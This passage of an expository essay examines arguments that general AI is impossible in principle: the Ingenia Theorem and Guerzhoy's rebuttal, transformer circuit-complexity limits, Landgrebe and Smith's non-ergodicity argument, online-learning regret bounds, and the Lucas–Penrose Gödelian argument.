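A search that is certain to succeed can still be hopeless, because it may take trillions of years. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to defend the infeasibility claim. Other researchers have used it to prove limits on transformers.

### Polynomial time and NP-hard problems

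Suppose a problem takes $n$ symbols to write down. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps takes 10,000, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A method that tries every string of 100 zeros and ones takes $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

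Many problems seem hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a large jigsaw with no helpful pattern. Finding the right arrangement may take unfeasibly long, but anyone can see whether a finished puzzle is correct. The class P contains the problems that are quick to solve, and NP contains those whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for everything in NP. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring territories match.

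Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, no NP-hard problem has a fast general solution. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) still described the question as unsettled at the end of November.

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case, so knowing that a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to show that a particular instance is hard. Satisfiability (SAT), for example, is the task of finding values for variables that meet a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". SAT is NP-hard, but Guerzhoy points out that it becomes tractable if each condition mentions only two variables. Setting one variable then often forces another, which forces another, so a program can follow the chain and quickly check whether it ends in a contradiction. With three variables in a condition, ruling out one option still leaves two, and the possibilities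 multiply.

An NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. Researchers had widely assumed that SAT with three variables per condition does, which is called the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof, together with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial, so they don't settle P versus NP. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) describes them as purely theoretical.

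A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems of growing size. This is too strong, since the security of online payments depends on certain problems being infeasible in practice. Cryptographers need more than NP-hardness, though. They look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, because a cipher that was hard to break for only a few keys would be useless.

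### Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to learn

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant brought computing time into the theory of learning. In his framework, a class of functions is learnable if a single polynomial-time method works for every function in the class, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The method doesn't have to be perfect. From random examples it must produce a rule $h$ that satisfies

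$$\Pr[R(h) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $R(h)$ is the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the method must have at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of new cases. Researchers call this "probably approximately correct" learning. The class may be quite narrow, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such learning.

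A short calculation shows that the main obstacle is usually time and not data. Suppose that some program at most $K$ bits long always gives the right answer, and that a learner could somehow test every program of that length. A program that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of fitting $m$ random examples. There are fewer than $2^{K+1}$ programs to consider, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ no bad program fits all the examples once

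$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[(K+1)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

For a program of a million bits, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.01, about 69 million examples are enough. A program twice as long needs only about twice as many examples. But without a shortcut, the learner would have to test around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs.

Cryptographers build functions so that there should be no shortcut to finding the secret key. One such function might take a message and a 128-bit key, scramble them together and return yes or no. Anyone with the key can compute the answer in an instant. Each example of a message with its answer rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after 150 examples almost certainly only the true key fits. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would still need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

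Learning a function built from a good cipher amounts to breaking the cipher, because a program that predicted the function's answers even slightly better than a coin flip would have found a pattern that a good cipher must not have. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this connection to show that a fast method for learning logical circuits in general would break cryptography. If cryptography is secure, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

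Choosing its own questions can help a learner. *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020) notes that for some kinds of circuit, researchers know of efficient methods that learn from the answers to chosen inputs, but know of none that learn from random examples. A robot or a scientist can choose inputs in this way, but a program trained on a fixed dataset can't. Even a learner that can experiment would fail on strong ciphers, because cryptographers design them to withstand attackers who choose their own messages.

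People can't learn a strong cipher from examples either. Someone shown its outputs would conclude that they look random, and a program could reasonably do the same. To use this kind of result as an argument against machines, a critic has to show that something people do, or can learn, is as hard for a machine to learn as a cipher.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that human behaviour as a whole is infeasible to learn. Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has flawless data and any learning method she likes. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and each behaviour is another string, from a set $B$ of all possible behaviours. A smaller set $B_s$ contains what a person might do in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She must then find a program, at most $K$ bits long, for an algorithm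 $A$ such that

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}[A(s)\in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

The left side is how often the algorithm does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is how often a random choice would do so, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance. This margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. For example, if one behaviour in four is human-like, $n$ is 1,000 and the margin is $1/n$, the algorithm's behaviour has to be human-like at least 25.1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success, $\delta(n)$, doesn't shrink too fast either.

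Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They let her restrict the search to programs that run quickly, so any difficulty comes from finding the program, not running it.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program at most $k$ bits long predicts the answers perfectly, or no program of that length is right with probability above

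$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{n^{1-\gamma}}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and inputs of 10,000 bits, the possible advantage over a coin flip is one part in $2^{100}$. The task is to say which case holds. It sounds easy because the cases are so far apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

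1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its inputs as "situations" and its answers as "behaviours", and set $K = k$.
2. Run the supposed method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
5. If it clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of the method has a reasonable chance of producing a program that beats 50%. Even if that chance is only 1 in 100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program beats chance, the method can't produce one. Running the method many times therefore distinguishes the two cases correctly almost every time, and does so in polynomial time. This contradicts Hirahara's result, given the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution even for methods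 that make random choices, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", or even like one coherent part of it such as language or perception. They argue that working on one part at a time doesn't help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect their errors to remain enormous however much they improve. Van Rooij called human-level AGI "impossible" in the Dutch technology magazine Computable, and the article said there would never be enough computing power for it.

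A more careful summary of her talk about the theorem, in Neerlandistiek (2024), says that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because practical machine learning depends on such assumptions.

The time frame doesn't follow from the theorem either. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as $n$ increases without limit. It doesn't determine how large $n$ is in real situations or what engineers can do in thirty years. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the task would take an astronomical number of examples. But in the yes-or-no case that their proof uses, the earlier calculation shows that the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the program, so only the computing time could be astronomical.

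### The assumption about human data

Guerzhoy first circulated his reply in 2024. It was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He objects that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution a computer can sample from quickly.

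The difference appears in the first step of the proof, which applies the learning method to an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on that problem, and no contradiction would follow, so the proof works only for a method that can learn from every such distribution. It therefore shows that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists had known since Valiant.

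The same proof implies that learning to sort the ImageNet photographs is intractable too. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning whether an image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is below 128. This task is certainly tractable, yet it could replace "human behaviour" in the proof without changing the mathematics. The brightness example rules out a reply that is still possible for ImageNet, that the task really is intractable and researchers got lucky.

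He also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Perfect data and a low pass mark do make her job easier, but replacing human behaviour with arbitrary data may make it much harder, and nobody has shown that it doesn't.

The theorem's low pass mark also causes a problem when the data come from humans. Suppose the situations are conversations and the behaviours are all possible strings of 50 characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a random one is almost never something a person would say. A one-line program that always answers "Sorry, what do you mean?" gives a plausible human reply far more often, so it passes. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore wrong, at least for conversation, to say that real AI systems fail to meet even this low standard. Making a program that replies sensibly nearly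 every time would be a far more interesting task, but the theorem doesn't show that it is intractable for human data.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of the features that make it hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't offer one. $\mathcal{D}$ isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it, and he says the paper and van Rooij herself imply that this matters. But the condition excludes very little, since it allows a distribution in which people constantly utter strings that break every rule of grammar.

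Another possible repair is to find a human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption. If the training data contain only messages and their encrypted versions, and the key is secret, no program can learn to predict the encrypted versions. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural learning problem, and that anyone can make learning impossible by leaving out necessary data. If the data include the working on paper, or computer code for the same algorithm, learning may become easy. A person who didn't know the key couldn't predict the encrypted versions either, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less capable than a person.

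A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, which can make the right program easy to find even where a blind search is infeasible. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a suitable bias for human-level learning. He doesn't claim to have shown that such learning is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved AGI inevitable.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct answer. In their original paper, they explain apparent successes by saying that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. More rigorous tests do sometimes expose large differences between AI and people. But if every success counts as a sign of weak testing, no test result could count against the theory. The argument would then depend entirely on the mathematical proof, which Guerzhoy's objection shows is not enough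 to support it.

### Did evolution solve an intractable problem?

Guerzhoy's argument from evolution applies to any claim that human-level language is intractable to produce. It assumes physicalism, the view that people are entirely physical. Under that assumption, anyone who makes such a claim must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. A selection effect might make the unlikely event seem less strange, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it. Guerzhoy would still rather doubt that P and NP differ, a doubt he calls only "somewhat uncommon" among experts.

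Developments since then haven't made that choice clearly better or worse. The October results on the exponential time hypothesis are a reason to be less sure of widely held beliefs about hardness. But Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP, again with a formal version in Lean. VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently using arithmetic. The proofs don't settle P versus NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far away.

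A critic of machine learning doesn't have to accept either of Guerzhoy's options. The Ingenia Theorem is about learning to imitate people from samples of their behaviour. Evolution had no such samples and involved a different problem, since organisms varied and those that coped better with their surroundings left more descendants.

Engineers can also work on that different problem. Whatever learning method Dr. Ingenia uses, her only information is a collection of samples. A program that practises tasks and is rewarded for success gets information from the results of its own actions, and it can improve without reproducing anyone's behaviour. Whether such a program could become a general open-ended learner is an open question that the theorem doesn't cover.

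Guerzhoy also overlooks a point from his own reply to the theorem, that a problem can be NP-hard in general while a particular case is easy, as with SAT formulas that have two variables per condition. Evolution produced one kind of language user on one planet. That could have happened even if P and NP are different and the general problem of producing minds is intractable, if our case was one of the easier ones. Engineers have reason to be interested in the same easy case.

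Engineers might still lack the resources to repeat what evolution did. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to work with, and a process can be tractable in the technical sense while needing far more resources than anyone could supply. This would be a reasonable argument for infeasibility, but it would need an estimate of the resources required and of how much engineers can avoid using, which proofs of NP-hardness don't provide.

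A child learning to talk resembles Dr. Ingenia more closely than evolution does. The child hears samples of what people say in different situations and becomes a competent speaker within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the child is born with a human brain, so evolution has already done the hard part. This is plausible, but it describes an inductive bias. The remaining difficulty, as in Guerzhoy's argument, is finding a starting point from which the rest is learnable, and nobody has proved that only evolution could find one.

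### What a transformer can compute before it answers

Complexity theory has produced much firmer results about particular model designs. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words at once. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of calculation before it produces its next word, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that has to answer immediately can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. These are the functions that circuits of a fixed depth can compute using threshold gates, which output "yes" when enough of their inputs are "yes". The class is narrow, but it includes adding and multiplying long numbers and sorting a list.

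Circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size seem unable to keep track of a changing situation. One example is working out which of five cups in a row ends up in the middle after a long list of instructions such as "swap the second and fourth cups". There are only 120 possible arrangements, and a child could follow the instructions one at a time. Yet theorists believe, though they long lacked a proof, that no such circuit can do this for lists of every length. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes fewer rounds, but the number still grows with the list, from 10 for about a thousand swaps to 20 for about a million.

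The number of layers needed grows so slowly with the length of the list of swaps that 100 might be plenty for any list that anyone would write. Working out what an arbitrary computer program will have done after a million steps is harder, because no known general method is much quicker than going through the steps in order. A transformer that must answer at once doesn't have enough layers to do that.

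The limit changes if the model can write before it answers. After each swap it can write down the new arrangement of the cups, then read that back along with the next instruction. Each pass through the layers then handles only one swap, and the number of passes grows with the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers with the right weights and a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P, meaning those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

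The original theorem therefore supports a sound claim about one method, transformers that answer without intermediate steps. Developers can avoid this limit by letting the model write out those steps, as current reasoning models do. Similarly, the limits that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved for single-layer networks in 1969 don't apply to networks with more layers.

These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and don't guarantee that training will find those weights. Intermediate steps can also help training find them. Guerzhoy, discussing people who use pen and paper, argues that a calculation that is very hard to learn from its inputs and outputs alone may be much easier to learn if the training data include the steps in between.

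A polynomial-time learning algorithm is a program, so in principle a transformer could run one in its written steps while its weights stayed frozen. That removes one theoretical argument against learning through in-context notes. But every step takes up space in the context, and the theorem assumes that this space grows with the problem. A real model's context has a fixed limit, and once it is full the model has to discard some of its notes, compress them or store them elsewhere.

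## Arguments from minds, organisms and changing environments

The results on computing time concern learning problems that someone has already stated mathematically. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think general AI fails before that point, because nobody can describe an intelligent creature, or the world it lives in, well enough for a computer to use the description. Other defenders of the in-principle claim start from Gödel's theorem or from the behaviour of living things.

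### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith began with conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in full, and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. They widened this to all human intelligence in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and Landgrebe and Smith's essay of October 2026 puts it most compactly. It comes down to five steps:

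1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past behaviour is a poor sample of what they will do later.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing equations or by training a network on data.
4. A computer can only run mathematical models, so a generally intelligent computer would need a model of this kind.
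5. General AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", such as most engineered devices, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. The philosopher Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) lists the seven features that make a system complex in their sense. Its parts change over time, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on them at once. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny initial differences can grow large. The remaining feature is non-ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith now treat as the formal core of their case.

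### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Suppose a quantity $X$ varies over time. You can average it by following one case for a very long time, or by looking at a very large number of cases at once. The process is ergodic with respect to $X$ if both averages agree:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

The left side is the average over time for one case, and the right side is the average across cases.

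Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged across players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

But a player who keeps going wins about half of her rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9. Her typical factor for a single round is the square root of that:

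$$\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.949$$

She therefore loses about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results for someone who started with $100 are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Anyone who judged the gamble by the average across players would accept it and probably lose nearly everything. So averages over many cases can mislead badly about what will happen in a single case, such as one person's life.

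A machine could easily learn this gamble, though. A few hundred rounds would be enough to establish that the only multipliers are 1.5 and 0.6, each occurring about half the time. The machine could then work out the typical decline and even find a way to profit. If a player stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round, a win multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. The example illustrates non-ergodicity but gives no reason to think that non-ergodic processes are unlearnable.

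### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process always produces distribution shift, so the usual guarantee that a model will work on new cases never covers human intelligence or its surroundings. Their book, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), describes a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" from which nobody could draw adequate samples.

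But a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. For example, someone draws one of two coins from a bag, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and flips it forever. Across many draws, half of all flips are heads, but the share of heads in any one sequence settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the later flips in a sequence follow the same distribution as the earlier ones, and 20 flips are nearly always enough to tell which coin was drawn.

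Some shifts are also harmless. If a program learns the right formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit from winter readings, it will still be correct in July, when temperatures fall outside its training data. A shift does more damage when the rule itself changes, so that the same input needs a different answer, but a learner that keeps adjusting may catch up.

The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't prove failure. Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that every possible learner fails on the kinds of change the real world produces, and their equations don't establish it.

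Conversation is a useful test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument because they were so definite about it. According to Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, wrote that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its developers had certainly not collected every possible conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can still appeal to the words "full generality", since chatbots sometimes respond badly, but people do too.

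### Could a computer simulate a brain?

Since the brain is a physical system, perhaps a computer could just simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith set out this objection in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how its state changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator $U(t)=e^{-iHt/\hbar}$ turns the state of a closed system into its state a time $t$ later. Here $\hbar$ is a constant of nature and $H$, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy.
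3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as anyone likes.

They reply that the principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, is an unproven conjecture. They add that using it would require knowing the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all of this. Even an exact simulation of one brain, they say, would reproduce only a single course of events and could not predict an open environment.

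They are right about the principle, and surely right that nobody can measure the exact state of a living brain. Even much simpler nervous systems are hard to model. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them, but as Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023, nobody could yet model its behaviour.

Their last reply is weaker, because a real brain can't predict an open environment either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to events in such an environment without preparation, so an exact simulation of a person, connected to a body and sense organs, should too.

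The objection also doesn't require a simulation to start from the exact state of a real brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. Simon uses a similar comparison against them. Forecasters can't say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. In the same way, a simulated brain might make different choices from any particular person and still be intelligent. People are no less intelligent after a night's sleep, even though nearly every molecule in their brains has moved.

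Landgrebe and Smith argue that because intoxication quickly impairs intelligence, intelligence needs the whole system working properly. Intoxication does show that some details of the system matter a great deal. Nobody knows how many do, so simulating even a generic brain might be far beyond any foreseeable engineering. But a claim of impossibility in principle requires showing that nobody could ever find a good enough model.

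### "Cannot" and "do not know how"

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith have not shown this. They need to show that no possible mathematical method can model complex systems, but in his view they support only the claim that no known method can. They say they mean the kind of impossibility found in the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. But the proof about the halting problem assumes that some program solves it and derives a contradiction, and Rapaport finds no such proof in their book.

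In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He may be right, but this is a forecast about what mathematicians will discover.

Rapaport also rejects the inference that if we can't model people, we can't build intelligent machines. He distinguishes *emulating* a person, or reproducing how she arrives at her behaviour, from *simulating* her, or producing the same behaviour by any method. He argues that general AI needs at most simulation and only has to come within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder could reach the moon and concludes that nobody can get there.

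Machine learning makes this objection stronger, because engineers don't need a theory of what a trained network will do. They write a fairly simple training procedure, and the network's behaviour develops from the data. Landgrebe and Smith would call the result a partial model, so the question is whether a partial model can be good enough. They deny that they demand perfection, and say that nobody can emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. Yet Rapaport quotes their book as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural environments, even though people do such tasks with inexact predictions all the time.

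Simon turns this into a dilemma about what it means to cope with a complex world. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, then people don't cope, since they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, then people do cope, but nobody has shown that a computer couldn't. Landgrebe and Smith reject Simon's reconstruction of their argument, but they still need to explain how a brain without an accurate model of its surroundings can do what a machine without one never could.

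Their explanation, as Simon presents it, is that people are dynamically coupled to their surroundings: brain, body and world keep adjusting to one another without anyone computing a prediction. The standard example is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine without any part of the governor predicting anything. But Simon points out that a governor is itself a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, so coupling can't be what separates organisms from machines.

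In the newer edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind skills like riding a bicycle. Hubert Dreyfus had earlier thought this know-how beyond computers, and Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could ever supply training data for it. This is a fair point about written text, but a child learns to ride without written data, by wobbling and falling. A robot with sensors can collect that kind of data too.

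### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Some guarantees from the study of online learning hold even if the future doesn't resemble the past. In online learning, a learner repeatedly makes a prediction, finds out the answer and adjusts.

Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, describes a standard method called Hedge. Suppose a learner has to predict each day whether it will rain, and can consult $N$ experts, which may be people or programs. An expert's loss on any day is between 0 (perfect) and 1 (completely wrong). Hedge works as follows:

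1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Choose an expert at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. Once the answer is known, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss and $\eta$ is a small positive number.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next day.

The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turns out to have been best. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, the regret after $T$ rounds satisfies

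$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 a round. In this case $\eta$ is about 0.074, so a completely wrong prediction cuts an expert's weight by about 7%. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263. The regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, because the square root of $T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

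The proof keeps track of the total weight $W_T$ of all the experts. Let $L$ be the learner's expected total loss and $L^*$ the best expert's. The total weight is at least the best expert's own weight, and a standard inequality limits how large it can be:

$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le W_T\le N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses:

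$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is the loss from finding the good experts slowly, and the second is the loss from overreacting to single rounds. The chosen $\eta$ makes the two terms equal.

The proof does not depend on where the answers come from. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the bound holds for every sequence of bounded losses, and that no other algorithm has a better worst-case rate. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this kind of weighting does as well on arbitrary sequences as ordinary training does on data from a fixed distribution.

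This is compatible with Putnam's method for defeating a predictor. Someone who always makes the less expected answer come true can cause the learner an expected loss of at least one half per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. But the bound then implies that even the best of the thousand experts lost at least 4,814, so the learner does badly only because all the experts did.

So the lack of a fixed distribution doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee. But this guarantee leaves out much of what open-ended learning requires. It compares the learner only with its experts, so the learner can meet it and still perform badly if all the experts are bad. Someone also has to supply the list of experts, whereas an open-ended learner would have to keep inventing new ones.

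The bound also compares the learner with the best *single* expert over the whole run. Suppose one expert is always right for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and then always wrong, while another does the reverse. Each makes 5,000 mistakes, so the learner could make about as many and still satisfy the bound, although someone who switched experts at the right moment would make none. Neuteboom explains that this can be remedied by starting new copies of the algorithm at different times and letting another algorithm choose among them. With well-chosen starting times, only 14 copies need to be running at round 10,000, and the regret grows slowly over every stretch of rounds, including those after a change.

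A more serious limitation is the assumption that the learner's choices don't affect what happens next. This is true of weather forecasts, but most actions change something. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore proposes "policy regret", which compares the learner's result with the result it would have had if it had acted differently from the start. When a learner sees only the results of its own choices, no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, one particular first move might lead to losses in every later round, and the learner can't know in advance which move that is.

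*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves a related limit for games against an opponent that adapts. If the opponent has unlimited memory or keeps changing how it responds, no learner is guaranteed to learn from a reasonable number of samples. The paper proves that a guarantee is possible if the opponent has a short memory, responds in a fixed way, and gives similar responses to similar strategies.

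Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably cite these results, which are more precise than the appeal to ergodicity. But the results concern worst-case environments, and a person who made the fatal first move would be stuck too. Neither people nor machines can be guaranteed to avoid every irreversible mistake.

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops the fixed distribution in another way. He studies when a learner can eventually reach a low average error on inputs from an arbitrary random process. He proves that in one setting, where the learner can adjust to new inputs as they arrive, a single learning rule succeeds on every process for which success is possible. The inputs may keep changing forever, but the right answer for each input must stay the same, and the theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes.

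### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines, and Penrose later developed the argument. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system $F$ that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself. So if $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, and $G$ is true. According to the argument, a human mathematician can see that $G$ is true, so her mind can't be $F$, and the same reasoning applies to any other such system.

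Simon doubts that people can recognise the truth of $G$ for *every* consistent system. They would first have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could see that by inspecting a vast description of their own reasoning. The mathematician can prove only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that too.

*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) presents the difficulty as a dialogue. An experimenter gives a person the description of a machine that supposedly produces everything she says. She answers with the machine's Gödel sentence, and the experimenter asks whether she actually prints it. If the description is accurate, the machine prints whatever she prints. In the repaired version, which is close to Penrose's final argument, she states what she would assert on the assumption that she is the machine. This is the strongest reply defenders of the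 argument have, but it depends on her trusting that her own reasoning never leads to a falsehood.

Turing had already objected that the Gödelian argument applies only to machines that never make mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require this. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* disputes his objection, arguing that similar limits hold for machines that take random steps and are right only with some probability. Those limits count against machines only if people escape them, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Some sceptics also reject the argument. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes the method claim that present neural networks will not become generally intelligent at any scale, but includes an appendix against the Gödelian argument.

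The argument also has little to do with learning. A program can add $G$ to its axioms, which gives it a stronger system with a new Gödel sentence, and then repeat the step. It will never reach a system that proves every truth of arithmetic, but open-ended learning doesn't require one.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

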